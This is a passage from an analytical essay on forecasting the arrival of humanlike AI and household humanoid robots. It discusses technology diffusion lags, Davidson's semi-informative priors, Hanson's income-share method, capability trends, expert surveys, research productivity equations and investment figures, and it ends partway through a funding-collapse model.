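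Their method relies on technology adoption curves having similar shapes across countries. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* gives the example of landline telephone calls, divided by economic output, in the United States, Australia, Japan, Malawi, Pakistan and Burkina Faso. The six curves look roughly like a single curve moved sideways and up or down. Comin and Hobijn's model converts the sideways shift into an adoption lag, the time a technology takes to arrive in a country. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) also interpreted the vertical shift as the intensity with which a country uses the technology once it has arrived. If one country's curve looks like another's but 20 years later and half as high, the technology arrived 20 years later and the country uses it half as much.

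The average has stayed fairly stable as researchers revised the data. The working-paper version by Comin and Hobijn (2008) gave 47 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the sample to 139 countries and 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and sustainable energy, and found an average of 41 years.

The average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country is a poor basis for forecasting when rich countries will have household humanoids. The average covers every country in the sample, so poor countries that received a technology late raise it. It is therefore too long as an estimate of arrival in the United States. It also doesn't include the time from arrival until half of the people in a country use the technology, so it doesn't estimate when use will become widespread.

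Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve once the data include how heavily people use them. The curve fits best when the data record only whether someone has adopted a technology. Parity depends on the number of robots, not the number of owners, so the standard curve may be least reliable for forecasting parity.

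### Whether each technology spreads faster than the last

The international data give good reason to think that diffusion has sped up. Comin and Hobijn found shorter lags for newer technologies, as did the World Intellectual Property Organization's paper. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that lagging countries close the gap in a typical technology at about 4 percent a year, which would halve it in about 17 years. Countries caught up three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in earlier ones.

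Comin and Mestieri found that the gap between when rich and poor countries get a new technology has shrunk, but the gap in how intensively they use it has grown. AI may be following the same pattern. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) divided each country's share of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by its share of the world's working-age population. The result was about 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use rose strongly with income, though the figures cover only Claude, and people in some countries may favour other companies' products.

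Appel and colleagues also claim that AI is spreading at an unprecedented speed. By their count, AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet about five. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* concludes that AI's spread at work has been fast but has precedents. Much of the disagreement comes from the starting date. Appel and colleagues in effect start when chatbots reached the public, while the other paper starts with GPT-2, almost four years before ChatGPT.

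The table shows how much the measured speed of adoption for AI and the personal computer depends on the starting date chosen for each. It uses the milestones from *AI and the Two Margins of Work* and the points at which nearly the same share of workers used each technology.

| Start of the count | Computer, years to 46% of workers (1993) | Generative AI, years to 45% of workers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
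| Breakthrough: microprocessor (1971), AlexNet image-recognition network (2012) | 22 | 13.5 |
| First usable product: mass-market computers (1977), GPT-2 (2019) | 16 | 7 |
| Mass standard: IBM PC (1981), ChatGPT (2022) | 12 | 3.5 |

AI spread faster than the computer in every row, so that result seems reliable. But the margin ranges from 1.6 to 3.4 times, and a forecaster who extended the trend to the next technology would get very different dates from the two ends of that range.

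Whether generative AI has spread faster than the internet depends on which release is taken as its start. Internet use at work reached 42 percent six years after the commercial opening of 1995. Generative AI reached the same level about seven years after GPT-2 but little more than three years after ChatGPT. ChatGPT seems the fairer starting point, because few office workers could have done much with GPT-2, while ChatGPT, like the commercial opening of the internet, made a technology that specialists already knew available to everyone else. By that measure AI has spread faster than the internet, though the odd jump in the internet figures makes it unwise to say by how much.

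Even a real increase in speed may not carry over to the next technology, because each of these technologies relied on equipment that earlier ones had put in place. In 2000, half of American homes had a computer and about 40 percent had internet access. So most homes with a computer had gone online within five years, using machines that had taken more than two decades to spread. Generative AI reached people through computers, phones and internet connections they already had.

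Generative AI spread quickly among students at Middlebury College in Vermont. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students there between December 2024 and February 2025 and found that 82.5 percent used it for academic work, up from less than 10 percent before the spring of 2023. Only about a quarter of students responded, but a separate student-run survey found a similar share, 85.2 percent. Contractor and Reyes think it spread so fast partly because students didn't have to buy new equipment, could use free versions, and could replace several separate tools with one program.

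Humanlike software could spread over the same devices as ChatGPT. A humanoid robot could download its software just as quickly, but somebody still has to build, deliver and maintain each body. Home electricity and computers are closer precedents for the spread of these bodies than ChatGPT is, and both took more than 20 years to reach about 40 percent of homes.

Like the 32 durables that Kohli and colleagues studied, these records leave out technologies that failed. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a later version of Comin and Mestieri's paper, covers 25 "major" technologies, which researchers could only call major after they had succeeded. Electricity, the computer and the internet are on the common clock because they succeeded too. A forecaster who applies averages from such samples to humanoids assumes that humanoids will succeed.

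Selection can also exaggerate the speed-up. Data that end in 2010 cannot include a lag of 45 years for a technology invented in 1990. If the technology reached ten countries quickly but had not reached the other hundred by 2010, a simple average would include only the ten short lags. Older technologies have had time to reach the slow countries too, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from measuring newer technologies before they have finished spreading.

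## Whether past diffusion can date something not yet built

The adoption records for electricity, computers and the internet all begin with a usable product. A forecaster who applies them to humanlike beings takes the speed at which one thing spread and uses it to date another that nobody has built yet. Set out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Humanlike beings belong in the same class as past digital technologies.
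2. Those technologies took about N years to get from some stage X to a later stage Y.
3. Humanlike beings are now at stage X.
4. Funding, research priorities and the conditions of adoption will resemble those of the past.

It follows that humanlike beings will reach stage Y about N years from now.

How useful the records are depends on the choice of stage Y. If Y is use in half of all homes, stage X can be the first sale, and the history of the personal computer provides a value for N. If Y is the first working example, X must be something earlier, such as the start of research or the first patent, and adoption data do not cover the time between the two.

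### Computers as the comparison

Humanlike AI runs on computer chips, reaches its users over the internet and comes from companies that already sell software, so forecasts of its arrival should consider the history of such products. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, goes further and treats successive technologies as a single series. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises his view that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but the next one builds on it and rises more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential.

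Engineers, however, have pursued several kinds of human ability separately. *Digital People* (2004), a book on artificial beings, distinguishes four lines of work: building a body that moves, adding a mind that thinks, adding artificial senses, and imitating a natural appearance. These lines of work have not advanced together. For example, a chatbot has no body, and the robot receptionist Nadine resembles a person more in appearance than in function.

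A forecaster can respond by dating each part separately, using earlier software as the guide for the mind and, say, cars and household appliances for the body. This makes the comparison more reasonable for humanlike AI and humanoid robots. It doesn't help much with an artificial human, which can't be completed until the slowest of the four parts is ready. Adoption records contain no precedent for that delay, since they begin after each product's parts had come together.

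### Borrowing half a century

Some evidence suggests that extrapolating quantitative trends usually gives more accurate technology forecasts than expert judgement does. It comes from a 2012 review by Mullins, which Muehlhauser (2015) cites in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* as the most exhaustive check of old technology forecasts he had seen.

The lags people quote can rest on very few cases. An article in Quality Digest claims that major technologies can take about half a century to get from the first laboratory drawings to society. Its main example is the computer, which took 46 years to get from Alan Turing's description of a theoretical machine in 1936 to being named "Machine of the Year" by *Time* magazine in 1982. The lag is 37 years if counted from the first general-purpose machine, which the article dates to 1945. The other example is the internet, which took about 30 years,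 from the 1960s to the mid or late 1990s.

Lags of 30 to 46 years would give the forecaster a 16-year window, which is easier to defend than a single date. The window is still too narrow because it leaves out technologies that have yet to arrive, such as fusion power, whose full lags are still unknown.

### Choosing the start of the count

Even if the lag from laboratory to society is 50 years, the forecaster still has to decide which event in the history of humanlike machines corresponds to the first laboratory drawings. Three candidates are the workshop at Dartmouth College that founded AI as a field, the early Japanese humanoid robot WABOT-1, and the release of ChatGPT.

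| Start of the count | Year | 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop | 1956 | 2006 |
| WABOT-1 | 1973 | 2023 |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 2072 |

The forecast from Dartmouth failed, since nobody in 2006 lived among machines that could think like people. The forecast from WABOT-1 is not much better. Zaccone and colleagues assume there were only about 10,000 humanoids in the world in 2025, and if so, it is hard to claim that they had reached society two years earlier. The date counted from ChatGPT has not yet arrived, but a forecaster who starts there treats a technology that has already spread as a new invention. The public could use ChatGPT as soon as it came out, and within four years about 45 percent of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs.

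For consistency, the forecaster ought to choose the row whose starting point is most like the one used for the computer. The computer's half-century begins with a theoretical paper, and the closest match in the table is the Dartmouth workshop, which gives the date that failed. Lengthening the lag to 66 years would make the count from Dartmouth end with ChatGPT, but the forecaster would then be using the outcome to set the lag rather than predicting it.

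Start dates are easier to agree on once a product is on sale. Proposed dates for the first commercial personal computers, for example, differ by only three years. The method can therefore work for forecasting the spread of household humanoids after their launch, if the forecaster picks suitable comparisons. Before launch, the forecaster has to guess which of many laboratory events will later count as the beginning, and nobody in 1936 could have known that Turing's paper would be one.

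### The same conditions as before

Averages over many decades already include recessions, wars and changes of fashion in research, so a forecaster could argue that the next few decades need no separate adjustment for them. Some of the histories that Muehlhauser read date the first slump in AI research to around 1973, when American defence funding for AI fell. Investment grew again in the early 1980s.

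Some changes are too large to average out, though. Muehlhauser lists events that could break any trend in AI, including the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the end of steady improvement in computer chips, and a tipping point in the incentive to invest. He later thought that the tipping point in investment might have been happening while he was writing the list in 2013. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated soon afterwards that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. Other changes could slow progress. Fisher and Severini cite evidence that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years across a range of fields. Conditions are therefore unlikely to match the past, and it is unclear whether the difference makes the date earlier or later.

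A forecaster can still use the comparison with history without assuming equal conditions, by measuring the wait in research effort instead of calendar years. Tom Davidson's model of AGI timelines allows for this.

### Counting the years without success

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone isolated since 1956 who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether it has produced AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI arriving by a given year. By AGI he means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

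He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events with an unknown probability. Each year counts as a trial with the same chance of success, and at the outset every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). The rule goes wrong at the beginning, where it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten.

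Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, f. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is 1/(1/f + n). To get the chance of failing for another m years, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure together. Most of the terms cancel, and subtracting the result from 1 leaves

P(success within m years) = m/(1/f − 1 + n + m)

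When f = 1/2, this formula reduces to Laplace's rule. With f = 1/300 and 64 years of failure up to 2020, the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2 percent, for the 16 years from then to 2036, which is Davidson's figure for AGI by that date.

Nearly everything depends on f, so Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the model, treats the choice of reference classes as the most important part. Davidson uses four, and considers the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years, which at face value would make f about 1/76. But the list contains only successes, so he also makes a conservative estimate of a 25 percent chance of completion within a century, which gives 1/300.

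Davidson's other classes give mostly upper limits. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that f should be below 1/130. Researchers in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies, and he expects fewer than one to succeed every 20 years, which suggests a limit of 1/100. About 1 in 170 notable mathematical conjectures is solved each year, and this class has the best data but resembles AGI least. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value.

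Updating the count to 2026 gives the following chances of AGI by 2050, assuming it has not arrived by the end of this year. The last column excludes failures before 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable.

| First-year chance, f | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 2% | 2% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 16% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 24% |

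Moving the start of the count by 44 years changes the chance here by about one percentage point at the central value of f, because a forecaster who expected a long wait from the outset learns little from a few more decades of failure. The same change would move a forecast based on a fixed lag by 44 years.

The model is much less useful for naming a single date. At f = 1/300, a forecaster in 1956 would have given AGI even odds of arriving by 2255. After 70 years without AGI, the even-odds date has moved to 2395. Each further year without AGI adds a year to the remaining wait, which makes the even-odds date two years later.

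Davidson counts effort instead of years by defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on the field so far. One more researcher therefore counts for less as the field grows. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at a typical rate, 4.3 percent a year, gets the same result as it would from counting years. He estimates that AI research has grown faster, at about 11 percent a year, mainly because the number of peer-reviewed papers grew at that rate over two decades. Each calendar year of AI research then counts for about two and a half years in a typical field, and the central chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 to 8 percent. The same conversion raises the chances for 2050, counting from 1956, from 6 to about 11 percent at f = 1/300 and from 12 to about 18 percent at f = 1/100.

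Another variant counts increases in the computing power that developers use to train the largest AI system and gives a 15 percent chance by 2036. Davidson's overall estimate combines the three ways of counting and allows for the chance that AGI is impossible. He gets 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, though he finds anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible for 2036.

In a comment under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense, let alone one with a probability that bears on all later trials. Davidson's original model does make AGI more likely in 1957 than in any later year, which is strange. To test how much this matters, Davidson also modelled AGI as several independent achievements, all of them necessary, so that the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for decades and slowly falls.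 This changes the later figures little. If both models give the same chance of success in the first hundred years, their yearly chances differ by less than a factor of two after 35 years. At f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and to 6.9 percent with a hundred.

The evidence the model leaves out is a more serious problem. Davidson deliberately ignores how close AI systems have come to AGI, although someone who has used current systems knows much more than that AGI has not arrived. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI, but by 2026 it may make them too low.

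### Extrapolating what AI earns

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares how much of the world's income goes to human workers, machines, computers and AI. Far more goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. For this reason, Hanson puts even odds on human-level AI arriving by about 2150. He is very uncertain about the date but "pretty sure" that it won't come within thirty years. He was writing when the AI demonstrations in the news were GPT-3 and DALL-E, early generators of text and images.

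He gives no growth rate, though the timing depends heavily on it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI earns 0.1 percent of all income. Its share would have to double nine times to reach about half, which would take 126 years if each doubling took 14 years, but 18 years if each took two.

The method is attractive because income is harder to inflate than a demonstration. In 1983 Hanson read about impressive new AI demonstrations and wrongly concluded that human-level AI must be near, so he left graduate school in physics and spent nine years in AI research. He has since noticed that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.

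However, "rising very slowly" no longer describes the AI business. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the revenue of the AI company Anthropic was growing at an annualised 8,400 percent, which would multiply it by 85 in a year. One company's best months are a poor measure of AI's share of world income, but a forecaster applying Hanson's method today would have to use a much steeper trend than he did and would get an earlier date.

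Because of trends like this, Schubert (2026) doubts in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that a preference for solid evidence over speculation still favours late dates. A commenter on the piece replies that the revenue chart doesn't settle the question, since anyone could have extrapolated Tesla's best years until the company took over the world economy. Nobody expects that, because people understand what would prevent it. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to Hanson's slow trend. Decades of low income for AI were no reason to expect more of the same unless one also knew what was holding that income back.

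Income share also lags behind AI's ability, because a firm has to buy a system and reorganise around it before the system earns much. And if competition makes AI very cheap, its share of income could stay small even when it does a large part of the world's work. Hanson's curve is therefore better for dating when human-level AI spreads through the economy than when it first appears.

### Capability trends and surveys

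Forecasters who work from capability trends extend a measure of what AI systems can do until it reaches a chosen level. One such measure is the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long a person would take to do them. 80,000 Hours reports that AI models can now do software tasks that would take a professional a full day. If this length doubles every four months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in 32 months and a working life of 80,000 hours in 53. The second threshold is 40 times the first, yet the dates are less than two years apart. On a trend this steep, the choice of threshold matters less than whether the trend continues. It also matters whether long software tasks are a fair test of being humanlike, which the trend cannot show.

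*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, looks instead at how much AI speeds up programming. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The gain over working without AI grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Correcting for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the company's long-term trend, lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months, and the forecast uses five. At these rates, the gain would take between 13 and 33 months to grow another hundredfold. The starting level is also uncertain. The employees probably overestimate their speed-up, and one outside researcher estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole.

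Forecasts of this kind can change quickly. FutureSearch compared individual forecasters using a single definition of AGI, as AI that can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the AI Futures forecasters, moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier at the start of 2026.

Surveys and forecasting sites give a wide spread of dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, reports the latest large survey of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts in 2023. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The forecasting site Metaculus's list of AGI questions from July 2026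 shows its users' combined predictions.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
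| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The institute's dates are conditional on most of its panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel gave that a median chance of 80 percent. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40 percent (half of 80) than to 50.

The two dates from AI Impacts are 69 years apart, although they come from the same survey, which asked one group of researchers about tasks and another about jobs. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job as well, so ability alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Sarma and colleagues attribute it to deployment, which they think full automation requires. The answers may also differ simply because the questions were worded differently. Sarma and colleagues note that a change of wording can shift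 the dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. None of the dates in the table is for a humanoid robot, though some of Metaculus's AGI criteria include a robotics test.

Davidson's central estimate is a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2100, while Metaculus users expect it within about six years. The two forecasts use different definitions of AGI, but most of the gap probably comes from the evidence they use. Davidson estimates what an isolated observer who knows nothing about recent systems should expect, whereas Metaculus users have seen those systems and expect the progress to continue.

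### The record of earlier predictions

People have predicted thinking machines since before AI was a field, often by extending a curve. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, derived a law of accelerating progress from this, and extended the law to thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

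Early AI researchers were optimistic too, as Muehlhauser found when he traced their best-known predictions to the original sources. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until forty years after his prediction. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be able to take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. If the two descriptions refer to roughly the same event, he postponed its date by about 16 years between 1962 and 1970.

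Some of the most famous examples are less damning in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to do any human work within twenty years, but he also expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face jobs. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

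Researchers as a group were also more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The first group was wrong. The 50 years ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so whether the second group was also wrong depends on what counts as adult human intelligence.

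People often complain that human-level AI always stays the same distance away. Muehlhauser looked at a chart of published forecasts and judged that the median date had moved about a year later with each passing year, always staying between 10 and 50 years ahead. He suspects that people with no idea when something will happen choose a date in that range because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident.

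Recent forecasts no longer push the arrival date later as time passes. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI Impacts median for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Metaculus forecasts have gone from about 50 years away to about five. This makes it harder to dismiss current forecasts as the old habit of always predicting arrival the same number of years away. It doesn't show that they are right, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell which methods are reliable. Surveys and trend forecasts are also not fully independent evidence, because, as Muehlhauser notes, many of the experts in the older surveys had probably seen Kurzweil's extrapolations.

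### Disputes about history

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreement about whether AGI will transform society is mostly disagreement about history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI development to lead before long to AGI and a changed society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They say the two camps differ on three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people would recognise it, how long a period a prediction can sensibly cover, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They add that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and states that think it inevitable will race to be first.

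Much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* came from research by the forecaster Theodore Modis, but the two men interpret it differently. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve that will level off. Kurzweil has replied that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. As with early sales of any product, the data so far fit both curves.

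Modis himself misjudged where internet use would level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to its spread and expected it to settle at about 72 percent, though he did not offer the figure as a strict scientific forecast. About 92 percent of Americans now use the internet, and the share is still rising. His ceiling was 20 points too low even though he used a curve that levels off for a quantity that cannot exceed 100 percent.

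Sarma and colleagues offer some support for Fisher and Severini's view. They find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. But evidence about the technology does affect some of the disagreement. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later the agents had improved a great deal, and 80,000 Hours recounts that he was calling them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. The history of technology had hardly changed in that time, so it is unlikely to explain why his view did.

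Muehlhauser sometimes persuaded people to change their minds about what past AI predictions had shown, or about how to extrapolate from decades in which the field had little funding, but they rarely changed their dates for human-level AI. These people, at least, seem to have used history to justify dates they had reached some other way.

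## How funding and research priorities move the date

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI's abilities assume that someone will keep paying for the research behind it. Money buys researchers' time, computing power and, for humanoid robots, machines that can be broken in testing. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters say how their dates would change under different levels of investment, because a government or company can't learn from a bare probability what difference its own choices would make. To do this, a forecaster needs a rule for how much progress extra money buys.

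### What extra research buys

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with this equation:

(dA/dt)/A = α S^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of knowledge, measured through something that knowledge improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, and α is a constant. The left side is the proportional growth rate of A.

The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the growth. If λ is 3/4, twice the effort produces only 1.7 times the growth, for instance because some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at the same rate forever. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that a given effort produces.

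*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates β for several fields. It sets λ to 1 and measures S as research spending divided by the average income of university-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Its best-known result concerns Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The paper takes this growth as steady from 1971 to 2014 and finds that research effort rose by a factor of 18 over the same period, so a given amount of effort produced only an eighteenth as much growth by the end. Other choices of which firms' spending to count give factors between 8 and 26. (Counting Intel alone gives 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.) The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020)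 keeps the factor of 18.

The last column of the table follows from β and shows how many times more research it takes to keep growth at the same rate after A has doubled.

| Field | Years for research productivity to halve | β | Research needed after each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| American firms, by sales, over three decades | 6 | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
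| American economy, 1930–2015 | 13 | 3.4 | 10.6 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009, lower estimate | 11 | 4.5 | 23 times |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have the lowest β, because A grew much faster in chips. Each doubling made the next only slightly harder, but there were more than 20 doublings, and companies paid for them because demand for better chips kept growing.

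A few results went the other way. By one of two measures, research productivity in cotton growing rose, and in some kinds of cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. Humanoid robotics could be in such a phase, and a β from a mature industry would then make the forecast date too late.

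These results depend on measuring progress as a percentage. *Should-Read*, a short post from the American research organisation Equitable Growth, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Measured instead by the number of transistors each researcher adds to a chip per year, productivity rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Draft for comment*, an essay, agrees that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone implies stagnation. The equation supports this, because if research effort grows at a steady rate, knowledge eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

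Choosing a unit of progress for the forecast is difficult because nobody knows whether humanlike machines are a fixed number of discoveries or many doublings of some ability away.

With λ equal to 1, the equation also gives the total research effort that it takes to get from today's level, A₀, to a target level, A*:

total effort = (A*^β − A₀^β)/(αβ)

The total doesn't depend on how fast the money arrives. More funding gets researchers through the same amount of work sooner.

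### How much sooner

Suppose that humanlike AI arrives once effective research input reaches 1,000 times today's level. Effective input means spending multiplied by efficiency, the amount of useful research or computing that a unit of money buys. If spending triples and efficiency doubles each year, the input grows sixfold a year, and the wait is

ln(1000)/ln(6) = 3.9 years

If spending stays flat, only efficiency grows, and the wait is

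ln(1000)/ln(2) = 10.0 years

The figure of 1,000 is invented, but an error in it changes the arrival date less when funding is growing. If the true requirement is 10,000, arrival comes 1.3 years later when spending triples annually and 3.3 years later when it stays flat. Whether the requirement is a yearly level or a total also matters little. If researchers have to accumulate 1,000 times today's yearly input, the wait is 4.2 years with tripling spending and 9.4 years with flat spending.

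The assumption that spending keeps tripling each year matters more. After 3.9 years, spending would be 69 times today's level, which is hard to imagine in a field that already spends heavily. If spending triples each year for two years and then stays level, the wait is 6.8 years.

The example also assumes that λ is 1, that spending produces results immediately, and that efficiency doubles every year regardless of spending. The last assumption is doubtful, because better chips and training methods also come from research. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions. In the third row, efficiency follows the research equation with the β for chips, 0.2. It initially grows at the same rate as in the first row, and all spending counts as effort to improve it.

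| Assumption | Spending triples each year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every year, no duplicated work | 3.9 years | 10.0 years |
| The same, but λ is 3/4 | 4.6 years | 10.0 years |
| Efficiency depends on research effort, β is 0.2 | 2.3 years | 21.5 years |

If efficiency depends on research, the gap between generous and flat funding grows from 6 years to 19. Progress is slow under flat funding because each improvement is harder than the last and nobody adds researchers to compensate. With a β of 1.1, the value for firms' sales, arrival would take about 2,600 years under flat funding. This figure shows how much the date depends on β, which Bloom and colleagues did not estimate for AI; it isn't a serious forecast.

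### What investors are paying for

Software has attracted far more money than robot bodies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion worldwide in 2024. The largest estimate below for humanoid robots that year is $2 billion, including their control software.

Estimates of funding for humanoids differ widely. *State of Robotics* (2026), by F-Prime, a venture capital firm that invests in the field, covers the Americas, Europe and Israel but not China. It combines humanoids with robot foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that control robots. State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids* counts investment in humanoids. Lichtenberg (2026), in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, reports Bank of America's estimate that funding was $0.7 billion in 2018.

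| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| F-Prime, humanoids and robot foundation models, without China | $2.0 billion | $6.1 billion |
| State of AI, humanoids | $1.4 billion | about $3 billion |
| Bank of America, humanoids | not given | $4.3 billion |

The growth rates differ even more than the totals. F-Prime's figure tripled in a year, as in the worked example, and rose twentyfold from 2023. State of AI's figure roughly doubled, which would lengthen the wait in the example from 3.9 to 5.0 years. Bank of America's figures imply average growth of only about 30 percent a year since 2018, which would lengthen the wait to 7.2 years.

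A single deal can change these totals considerably. According to State of AI, the robot maker Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, about a third of the year's investment in humanoids. F-Prime found that all the growth in robotics funding over two years came from rounds of at least $50 million, while smaller rounds stayed flat.

One year's funding for a technology may be a poor guide to the next year's. By F-Prime's count, funding for self-driving vehicles reached $8.4 billion in 2024, including $5.6 billion raised by the robotaxi company Waymo, and fell to about $1 billion in 2025. Waymo then raised $16 billion early in 2026, so it would have been wrong to infer from the 2025 drop that investors had given up on the technology.

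Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because investors bet their own money. State of AI's experience suggests some caution about treating investment as a sign of near-term demand. It predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because the robots were expensive, hard to integrate and uncertain to find buyers. Investment rose instead. State of AI now attributes its mistake to expecting a lack of buyers to hold back capital so soon, but maintains that its doubts about deployment may prove right.

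Investors in the regions that F-Prime covers put about $25 billion into self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2025, but F-Prime still considers Waymo the only Western company with robotaxis or trucks in meaningful use. A forecaster can infer from funding on this scale that many engineers will be working on a problem, but not how hard the problem is.

### When funders lose patience

AI research has lost its funding before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and judged that it had fallen far short of its promises. Methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Lighthill rated practical automation and computer models of the brain above attempts to build general-purpose robots, the work closest to humanlike machines. The British government then stopped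 supporting AI research at most universities, around the time of the cuts in American defence funding.

The money that returned in the early 1980s went largely to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. From 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, and the American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI spending. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) attributes the slump partly to heavy investment by industry and government that dried up once the limits of expert systems became clear. Research was also concentrated in a few firms and laboratories and relied on a single approach, so the whole field suffered when that approach failed.

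Roman and Bertolotti built a mathematical model in which such collapses happen without any shock from outside. For a single product, it tracks supply x, unmet demand y and investment z:

dx/dt = bz − hx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

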